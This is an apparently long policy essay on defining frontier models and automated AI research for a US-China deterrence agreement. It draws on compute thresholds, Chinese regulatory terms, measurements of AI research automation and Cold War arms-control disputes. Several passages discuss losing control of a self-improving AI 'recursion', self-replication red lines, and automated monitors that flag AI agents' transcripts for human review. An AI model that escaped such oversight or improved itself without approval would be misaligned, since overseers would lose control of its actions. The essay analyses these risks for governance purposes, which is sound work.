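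The administration finalized the details of its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). They were still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public did not know, among other things, which models were covered. American companies' open-weight models are reportedly exempt (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

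The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and proposes that federally funded research centers check the work. That might reassure Americans, but a Chinese official still could not read the threshold and would have no reason to trust an assessor that works for the Pentagon.

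### Chinese definitions

"Frontier model" is usually translated into Chinese as 前沿模型, and "frontier AI" as 前沿人工智能. The word 前沿 means the leading edge of a field, as in 前沿科学 ("cutting-edge science"), so it describes a model's position relative to others and implies no numerical threshold. If a treaty used 前沿模型 without defining it, a Chinese reader would have little reason to think of a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

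China's main official guidance grades risks instead of singling out a class of models. The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), sorted risks by type, from biased training data to help with making chemical weapons. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added a grading system (风险分级). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the grading takes into account an AI system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its application. None of these is a compute threshold. The framework isn't binding, but ten days after Version 2.0 was released, the standards body behind it invited organizations to help draft a formal standard for grading.

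Two of the three factors concern how people use a system. A modest model that helps run a national power grid could therefore get a higher grade than a far more capable one inside a laboratory. The internal model in the example might score high on intelligence, but it has one user.

China's binding 2023 rules on generative AI have a similar gap. They cover services offered to the public in China and exempt organizations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. The strictest requirements apply to services with 舆论属性或者社会动员能力, the ability to influence public opinion or mobilize society. This is a kind of threshold, but it is based on domestic political influence.

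The Chinese text closest to American usage, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (前沿人工智能风险管理框架), comes from outside the government ministries. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published it in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. Developers are supposed to suspend development or deployment of a model that crosses a red line. These thresholds describe dangerous abilities, so they belong with the capability tests. Developers set the framework's red lines for themselves, whereas in deterrence a red line carries a threat from somebody else. If an interpreter missed this difference, the other side could mistake a safety recommendation for an ultimatum.

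Sheehan and Singer, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, judge that Beijing wrote Framework 2.0 mainly for Chinese regulators and companies rather than to prepare for an international agreement. So American negotiators should probably not treat the framework's lack of a compute threshold as China's opening position.

### Is "frontier" an American category?

Some Chinese experts object to the term "frontier," including Dong Ting of Tsinghua's security center, who considers it centered on American companies. Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that other parties also describe AI risk in ways that suit them. In her account, Europe emphasizes ethics, where it can build on its experience regulating data, and China describes AI safety as a global public good, which challenges Western dominance. She adds that companies choose safety benchmarks that suit their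 own methods. If she is right, negotiators would argue over capability tests as much as over the word "frontier," because each side would prefer tests that make its own models look harmless.

One argument for a shared definition is that the most capable systems carry the largest risks wherever they are built. A model that can disable a power grid is as dangerous in Hangzhou as in San Francisco. The Shanghai framework supports this argument, since Chinese researchers chose to apply the word 前沿 ("frontier") to their own country's models. A high threshold would also put much of the burden on American companies, because they have more chips and can train more models above it.

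The reply is less convincing as a general account of AI risk. SB 53 includes a finding that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future. Framework 2.0 warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and criminals don't need the world's best model. But MAIM is about one state gaining a decisive lead over another, and a state is unlikely to do that with a model that trails its rival's, so a focus on the most capable systems is hard to avoid.

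Dong concludes that a unified framework for AI risk is neither achievable nor necessary, and favors letting different approaches compete. Two governments could accept this conclusion and still define one category for one agreement. They could also avoid arguing about framing by using a plainer term. Investment treaties already use "covered investment" (涵盖投资) for whatever meets their definition, and "covered model" (涵盖模型) would work the same way.

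### Why domestic definitions don't suit rivals

Domestic laws depend on developers reporting to their own government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. In an agreement between rival states, the other side's companies would make the claims and its public bodies would check them.

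A rival state would not see most of the evidence, because SB 53 exempts reports of incidents and internal risks from California's public records law and lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets or national security. These protections are reasonable domestically, but they hide information a foreign government would want.

The American state laws also leave out government projects, although a rival might fear a secret government project more than any commercial one. New York's definition of "person" covers only nongovernmental organizations, so a military laboratory could not be a frontier developer. Both states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk.

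Timing is another problem, because a deterrence threshold has to apply while a project is under way, and most domestic duties begin only when a company releases a model or puts it to use. SB 53 applies earlier than most laws. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. But the law defines a frontier *model* as one that "was trained" with that much compute, so the model does not qualify during the run. Once the internal model in the example is finished, its developer can use it indefinitely without publishing a report on it. If the developer has enough revenue, it has to assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to the state, but it does not need permission.

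The rules may come to focus more on development. On November 18, 2026, California released recommendations for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Legislators have not yet enacted them, and a foreign government would still depend on California's account of the test results.

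Thresholds in domestic laws also reflect domestic politics. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, and a California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than that bill. SB 53's drafters wanted to spare smaller companies, which is a sensible aim for a state legislature but has little to do with what would alarm Beijing.

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a yearly review of the law's definitions, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027. Officials must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify that it applies. The same two criteria would suit negotiations between rival states well, although a rival state will usually have much less access than a Californian auditor.

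### A sample clause

The following illustrative clause combines a compute threshold with capability tests. The score of 75 refers to the imaginary scale used above.

> "Covered model" (涵盖模型) means an AI model, finished or still in training, released or unreleased, that (a) a developer has trained, or plans to train, with more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute; or (b) scores 75 or more on the tests in the Annex. "Developer" includes companies, universities, armed forces and other government bodies. Each Party shall declare a model under (a) before its training begins. Each Party shall test every other model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations before anyone outside the training team uses it. The Party shall test the model using the best tools available to the model's developer and report the score to the other Party. A covered model remains covered when better models appear.

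Part (a) covers the internal model before its training starts, and part (b) covers the distilled model. Applying part (b) depends heavily on honest reporting, because 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization could train the distilled model in about six days, and a rival would have little chance of noticing the run on its own.

The clause does not cover the open-weight model. Its government tests it and reports a score of 72, which is below the limit, and the developer publishes the parameters. Two months later, a company in a third country trains the model further and raises its score to 78. The new version meets the definition, but that company is outside both countries, and thousands of people already have the parameters needed to repeat the work. A limit of 70 would have covered the original model before its release, but as AI improves, that limit would soon cover ordinary commercial models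 that neither government fears.

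## Defining automated AI research

Negotiators could also define destabilizing activity as research that produces frontier models and is mostly carried out by AI systems. Many strategists consider this the most important red line, because such research could make a small lead decisive. Suppose two states make progress at the same pace and one is six months ahead. If the leader's AI systems double its pace for a year, its lead grows to 18 months, measured at the old pace. If they multiply its pace by ten, the lead grows to nine and a half years.

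### Intelligence recursion

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from present research, in which AI assists people. In their example, a developer builds one world-class AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human, then runs 10,000 copies of it, which together supply the labor of a million people. Hendrycks and colleagues assume a much smaller effect on progress, but note that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

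*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a state which started a recursion at full speed would probably lose control of it. A state that kept control might gain a "strategic monopoly," meaning complete dominance over its rivals. A recursion could therefore lead to either of the two outcomes that MAIM aims to prevent.

Hendrycks later suggested a more concrete red line in a post on X: "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research." He thought such a project would probably take months, during which a rival could notice and sabotage it. Because of the word "thousands", the line would not clearly cover a fleet of 900 AIs. Because of the word "fully", it would not clearly cover a larger fleet whose plans a human employee approves once a week.

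MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes the post and objects that the line comes too late. If a rival needs three months to detect the fleet and decide what to do, a tenfold speed-up gives the project two and a half years' worth of progress in that time. MIRI also expects AI's contribution to grow smoothly, so a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A laboratory can also get closer to automated research without aiming at it, since a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

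### What AI already does in laboratories

Lowering the threshold to any use of AI in research would solve the timing problem, but laboratories crossed that threshold years ago. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. AI now contributes to all four. Google reported in early 2026 that AI generated half of its new code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote the same year that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI.

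Both statements concern how much code AI writes, which is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. A 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, suggested that engineers whose AI tools wrote 90 percent of their code would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated the first. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records in July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude, its AI model, then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task,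 and a separate Claude model rated the result on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February, but it did none of the work with full autonomy.

METR, an American organization that tests AI models, measures ability instead of use. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. In METR's original results, the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for the model Claude Mythos Preview, close to the longest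 METR could measure without new tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) then added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the length of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes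 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. Each model received eight open-ended research problems and decided what to try, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, wrote and ran the programs. The models were compared with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computation as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, the leading models have doubled in efficiency about every three months since December 2025. Measured by final scores, the same models show no acceleration and double only every 14.6 months, so two governments could draw opposite conclusions about the pace of progress from the same experiment.

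TasteVal gave the models their problems, but models do less well when they have to find their own. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI systems write over 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The systems matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. People therefore still contribute most to research by choosing what to work on, and a definition of "fully automated" would have to cover that choice.

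### Four ways to draw the line

A usable definition has to specify a degree of automation between the use of a coding assistant and fully recursive self-improvement. It could be based on the share of work that AI does, the absence of human approval at certain steps, the resulting speed-up, or the computing power that AI researchers use. The table applies each criterion to a hypothetical laboratory with 100,000 H100 chips.

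| Definition | What a rival could observe from outside | Two honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by AI | Company statements, job advertisements, the number of human researchers | 92 percent of tasks, or 22 percent of working time |
| No human approval at set steps | Almost nothing, unless an employee or a stolen record reveals it | Approved, because a director signed the year's program, or unapproved, because nobody saw the individual runs |
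| Speed-up of progress | Release dates and test scores of public models | 10 times for research labor, or 2 times for overall progress |
| Computing power used by AI researchers | The size and power supply of data centers, but not what the chips are doing | 8 percent, or 58 percent with the experiments that the AI researchers design |

**Share of work.** The laboratory's staff completed 80 tasks that took 40 hours each, and its AI systems completed 920 that would have taken a person an hour each. AI therefore did 92 percent of the tasks (920 out of 1,000) but only 22 percent of the work measured in human hours (920 out of 4,120). A reader of Redwood Research's blog pointed out a further difficulty in a comment: AI changes what work a company does. The laboratory might have skipped most of the 920 tasks if people had to do them.

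A percentage also depends on who assigns the ratings. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a figure for Anthropic's research calculated by an Anthropic model. Anthropic's own tests of AI on real work could also give a lower figure than outside tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons based on benchmarks with those that companies report for their own work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

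A definition based on **human approval** comes closest to what "fully autonomous" means, and it fits the language of human control that both governments already use. It has to specify which decisions need a person's approval, because people can't approve all of them. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed over a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026. Approving a billion decisions at ten seconds each would have taken about 17,000 people working full time that month. Automated monitors do most of the checking instead. They flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for another look, and about 50 of those go to human reviewers.

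A definition could require a person to approve a few important steps, such as starting a large training run or using a new model to do research. Inspectors could then ask to see who approved each step, but they could not tell whether that person understood the plan or simply signed it.

A rival state cares more directly about how much AI speeds up research than about how a laboratory divides its work, but research labor and research progress can speed up by very different amounts. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* separates the two. Ten times as much research labor doesn't produce ten times the progress if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. If progress grows with labor raised to the power of 0.3, an illustrative figure, a tenfold gain in labor only doubles progress (10^0.3 ≈ 2).

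The best real estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which had access to staff interviews and internal training data, concluded that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) lists two lower estimates for comparison. One researcher had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times only six weeks earlier.

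Part of any acceleration has causes other than AI, such as more chips. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and concludes that AI alone speeds up progress by about 1.7 times. That is close to 2 raised to the power of 0.8, whereas taking 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 2 gives 1.8. The difference is trivial now, but for a tenfold acceleration the two methods give 6.3 and 8.2.

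An outsider would have struggled to make any of these estimates. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Mowshowitz adds that scores for public models alone could fit the view that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump, and that the acceleration is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. A rival relying on public information would therefore tend to notice the acceleration late.

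**Computing power.** In the imaginary laboratory, 8,000 chips run the AI researchers and 50,000 run the experiments they design. Either number could reasonably count as the computing power that automated research uses. The chips running the AI researchers could easily be hidden, because they would fill only a small part of a large data center. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token. If an H100 achieves 10 percent of its peak speed at this work, it can write about 124 tokens a second. Ten thousand AI researchers writing 100 tokens a second each would then need about 8,100 chips.

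From outside, chips running automated AI researchers would look the same as chips answering customers' questions. On-site monitoring could distinguish training from inference, but it couldn't separate these two uses because both are inference. The laboratory's own records are therefore the best evidence. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect figures on how companies divide their computing power, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but a rival state couldn't use them to check a particular laboratory.

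### Existing wordings

The closest thing to a text agreed by Chinese and Western experts is a statement from the March 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of talks between leading scientists. The scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance." The rule also covers building new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, but no government adopted the wording.

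The sentence is clear as a warning but raises several questions as a test. The word "and" seems to require people to help with the work as well as approve it, so a laboratory could break the rule by approving a project and then leaving it entirely to AI. The sentence also mixes what a system could do ("able to") with what a laboratory lets it do ("approval"). Coding agents routinely start more copies of the same model to share a task, and the scientists did not specify whether that counts as an AI system copying itself, or whether one general permission covers every copy.

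Company safety frameworks are more specific. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 sets its highest threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The speed criterion has a clear baseline, but a rival could confirm that OpenAI had met the criterion only after those months had passed. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 includes the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. An AI that fails this test could pass it once chips become cheaper, even if the AI does not improve.

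Anthropic's policy has defined "dramatic acceleration" as AI making two years' worth of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic already appears to have crossed this threshold. Her conclusion depends on the baseline, because METR's estimate of a twofold speedup compares the present with 2024 and 2025. If progress in those years was 20 percent slower than the 2018 to 2024 average, the speedup by Anthropic's definition is 1.6, below the threshold. If it was 20 percent faster, the speedup is 2.4.

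Some tests rest more on judgment than on measurement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Lifland and colleagues say that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Forecasters can use this definition, but inspectors could not check whether it has been met, because no company will ever have to make that choice.

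None of these company thresholds commits a developer to another country. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would create such a commitment. It does not use the word "automated", and it restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, whether people or AI systems do the work. Specialized applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

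Its drafters consider the restrictions necessary because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10²² FLOP, which the draft allows without approval, could achieve what now takes 10²⁴, the draft's upper limit. A single discovery can also deliver roughly two years' progress. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

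To enforce the restrictions, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only methods from an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. Interviews could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but automation weakens this part of the plan because AI systems can replace many of those people. According to the plan, once an AI system can automate much of AI development, governments would need to control inference as well as training, which requires more intrusive inspections.

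### Safety research and ordinary software

A ban on automated AI research would also stop work that both governments want. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) argue in *TASTE* that laboratories may have to automate safety research if automated AI development outpaces their ability to manage its risks. AI isn't yet very good at safety research. When they asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while human researchers did so an estimated 77 percent of the time.

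Exempting safety research would protect it but create a large loophole. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful as a researcher. The same AI system could also test a model for deception and then improve that model's programming skills, using the same chips. As with the word "manufacture" in the NPT, whether the exemption applied would depend on the purpose of the work, which a rival can't observe.

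Exempting safety research might not favor safety. Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than other AI research because improvements in safety are harder to measure. MIRI's drafters call a plan to rely on automated safety research an irresponsible gamble, since the first AI systems able to do the work might themselves be unsafe. But a total ban could leave people with worse tools for supervising the AI systems they already have. If negotiators cannot resolve this disagreement, they could keep the prohibition narrow and require laboratories to declare all automated research.

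A company that uses AI agents for ordinary software work, such as rebuilding a payments system, is not doing AI research, though it may use the same model as a laboratory's AI researchers and more chips. A definition based on what the model can do would cover both kinds of work, while one based on the work being done would exclude the payments system. The second definition would depend on honest records of what each agent was doing.

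### An illustrative graded clause

The clause below is illustrative, and its thresholds are invented. It starts with notification and delays prohibition for a year, much as MIRI's drafters would begin with transparency and add restrictions later. The limits are set in computing power, which inspectors can measure more easily than progress. The prohibition concerns human approval because that is closest to the danger. An "H100-equivalent" is the computing power of one H100.

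> An "AI research system" (人工智能研究系统) is an AI system that chooses, designs, runs or interprets experiments to improve AI models, including experiments on safety. A developer's "research capacity" is the average computing power it uses, over any 30 days, to run AI research systems and the experiments they design. (1) When a developer's research capacity exceeds 1,000 H100-equivalents, its Party shall notify the other within 14 days and report the figure every three months. (2) Above 10,000 H100-equivalents, the developer shall record who decided to begin each training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and who decided to use each new model as an AI research system. Its Party shall show these records to the other's inspectors on request. (3) Above 50,000 H100-equivalents, or if either Party presents evidence that AI has tripled a developer's rate of progress since signature, the Parties shall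 meet within 14 days, and the developer shall not increase its research capacity until they have met. (4) From one year after this agreement takes effect, no developer of any size shall let an AI research system begin a training run described in (2), or put a new model to work as an AI research system, unless a named person has approved that specific step in writing. An AI system may not give the approval.

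The imaginary laboratory has a research capacity of 58,000 H100-equivalents, so its government would have to consult the other side. If the clause counted only the chips that run its AI researchers, the figure would be 8,000, and the laboratory would not even have to keep records. The largest real laboratories would probably have to notify as soon as the agreement took effect. Each government would then have initial figures to compare with its own intelligence before any ban applied.

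A laboratory could still evade the clause by recording its AI researchers as customer service agents. It could also appoint one employee to approve every run without reading the plans. The records would show who approved each run and when, so inspectors could at least question an employee who had approved 400 runs in a week.

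## Settling disputes and keeping definitions current

A definition that two governments accept at signing can fail later. In the decades after the first SALT agreements, Washington and Moscow made different estimates of the size of the same explosions, classified the same missile differently, argued for six years about a radar's purpose, and disagreed about weapons that barely existed when they signed. AI changes faster than missiles did, so an AI agreement would probably face such disputes sooner.

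### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both sides understood the number, but each had to estimate the other's explosions from distant instruments that record how strongly the ground shakes. Seismologists convert the signal into kilotons with a formula of this kind:

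magnitude = *A* + *B* × log(yield) + correction for the test site.

The Americans had worked out *A* and *B* largely from their own tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so the same explosion looks larger there. As van der Vink and Paine explain in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the United States had evidence of the problem by the mid-1960s. When it exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

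In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that the estimates of Soviet tests needed correcting but, to avoid missing a violation, recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Because the scale is logarithmic, a legal test of 150 kilotons at a site with the same bias as the Alaskan one would still have looked like one of about 290 kilotons (150 × √3.75).

The Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Reagan (1987), in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, repeated the charge but acknowledged that his government was still reviewing its methods. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* had argued that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, instead attributed the charges to a failure to allow properly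 for geology. The Alaskan test supports their explanation, because the formula exaggerated its yield, which the Americans knew. In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, as quoted in a Federation of American Scientists document, concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with the limit.

Random error also caused confusion. American estimates had an uncertainty factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and a cheater ran an equal risk that it would measure 600 or more. Combining independent methods narrows the range. If each of *n* methods has an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* to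 the power of 1/√*n*, so two methods with a factor of 2 give 1.6 and three give 1.5.

The treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests for each distinct testing area, which could be used to correct the formula. But this exchange was due only on ratification. Some senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, and this delayed the data that would have helped to resolve their doubts.

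The two governments finally exchanged data in June 1988. That year they also held a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear test at the other's site. The American method measured how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole about 10 meters from the bomb. At the Nevada test, the cable reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while Soviet seismic instruments gave 140. At the Kazakhstan test, seismologists could measure the yield on site as well as from seismic waves. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the experiment led to ratification in December 1990, with a protocol that provides for both methods.

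### The SS-25 and the 5 percent rule

SALT II allowed each country one new type of ICBM and used the 5 percent test to decide which missiles counted as new. The Soviet Union declared the ten-warhead SS-24 as its new type. In February 1983 it began testing another missile, the single-warhead SS-25, and described it as a modernized SS-13, a design from the 1960s.

American officials replied that the SS-25 had far more throw-weight than the SS-13. They had trouble proving it because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), the United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13, and Soviet engineers encrypted much of what the SS-25 transmitted in flight. Moscow said that the Americans had miscalculated the SS-13's throw-weight.

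The Federation thought the evidence was too weak to establish a violation, but it suspected that Soviet negotiators had planned the loophole. After the two sides settled on 5 percent, the Soviet delegation had suddenly proposed that the rule restrict only increases. Reagan treated the missile as a violation and gave Soviet noncompliance as his main reason for ceasing to observe SALT II in 1986.

In the figures that the two governments exchanged under START in 1991, the SS-13 has a throw-weight of 600 kg and the SS-25 has 1,000 kg. According to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website, START's more detailed definition of throw-weight includes decoys and instrument packages but, at Soviet insistence, excludes the protective cover over the missile's front section. The later figures therefore don't strictly settle the earlier dispute, but a two-thirds increase is hard to reconcile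 with a 5 percent limit.

If an AI agreement applied a similar rule to new chips, its drafters could prevent much of this argument by recording each existing chip's speed and memory and how they were measured.

### What was the Krasnoyarsk radar for?

The other main agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defenses against long-range missiles. Large radars can guide such defenses, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. But it allowed large radars anywhere if their purpose was to track objects in space or to verify compliance.

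In 1983, American intelligence identified a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 750 kilometers from the nearest border and facing northeast across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it would track satellites. The Federation of American Scientists thought it would probably guide attacks on satellites, because it was so badly placed for early warning. Reagan concluded that it was mainly meant to detect and track missiles, and that together with other Soviet activities it might be part of preparations for a national missile defense.

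*Krasnoyarsk* (2019), an article by the arms control historian Michael Krepon on Arms Control Wonk, relays two former Soviet experts' account that the radar was for early warning after all. They said a legal site in the far north would have been very difficult to build on, so the defense minister and the General Staff chose a cheaper one inland and used space tracking as a cover story. The Federation had considered and dismissed this explanation, reasoning that the Soviet Union had plenty of experience building in the Arctic.

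Soviet officials conceded in an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, that the radar contradicted the treaty. In public, Moscow maintained the cover story. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *What matters at Krasnoyarsk*, Moscow offered to remove the radar's electronics if the United States kept to a strict reading of the ABM Treaty for another ten years. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted a clear violation in October 1989, and by the following May the Soviet Union had begun to dismantle the radar, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported.

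The location rule worked well because outsiders could see where the radar was and which way it faced. The exception based on purpose let Soviet officials defend the radar for six years. An AI agreement that limited large data centers but exempted those "for commercial use" would invite the same argument.

### Lasers and faster interceptors

The ABM Treaty allowed for the possibility that new technology might overtake its definitions. Article II described a missile defense system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In an agreed statement, the two governments said they would discuss specific limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers.

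Reagan wanted to develop a missile shield based partly in space. In October 1985, his administration announced that Article V applied only to the kinds of components that existed in 1972. Under this broad reading, the United States could develop and test lasers in space and would need Soviet agreement only to deploy them. Under the traditional reading, Article V covered space weapons of every kind, and the word "currently" only introduced examples. The administration said it would keep to the traditional reading in practice, and President Clinton's administration formally returned to it in 1993. The drafters had anticipated the technology and provided for talks about it, but they had not made clear what either side could do before those talks produced a result.

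A second gap concerned "theater" defenses, which protect troops and nearby cities from shorter-range missiles. The treaty did not limit these, but it prohibited giving them the ability to stop "strategic" missiles, a term it left undefined. By the 1990s, the United States was developing theater interceptors whose speed raised doubts about whether they complied. Negotiators worked on a dividing line between theater and strategic defenses from November 1993 until September 1997, when the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet republics signed agreements.

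The signatories accepted interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometers per second, as long as nobody tested them against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or farther than 3,500 kilometers. An intercontinental missile reaches about 7 kilometers per second. For faster interceptors, the signatories agreed on the same limits for test targets, but not on whether the systems complied with the ABM Treaty. They let each government judge its own systems, so nearly four years of talks settled only the less contested cases. The agreements never took effect. President Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, and President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

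### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to deal with questions like these. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The American advisers included a senior intelligence officer. The delegations met in private in Geneva at least twice a year. The commissioners could settle detailed procedures, such as how to dismantle a launcher, and could discuss suspected breaches, "ambiguous" situations and amendments. They could not rule that either country had violated a treaty.

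The table gives some of the questions they handled in the 1970s, from a State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed.

| Question | Raised by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Were extra Soviet silos meant for missiles? | United States | Soviet officials said they were launch-control centers, and American intelligence came to agree |
| Was a Soviet air defense radar practicing against long-range missiles? | United States | Soviet officials denied a breach, but the activity soon stopped |
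| Had the Soviet Union dismantled 51 old launchers on time? | United States | Moscow admitted that 41 were unfinished and held back new missile submarines until the work was complete |
| Had the United States properly dismantled a missile defense site in Montana? | Soviet Union | The Americans showed photographs from before and after |
| Could new American radars support a national missile defense? | Soviet Union | The Americans supplied technical information, and the Soviet side took note |

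Privacy helped with such cases, because a government could explain itself or quietly change course without appearing to admit wrongdoing. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, told the senators that the body had proved effective. He also favored leaving some terms general. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air defenses "in an ABM mode," and he thought an exact definition of that phrase would have shown the other side how to design around it.

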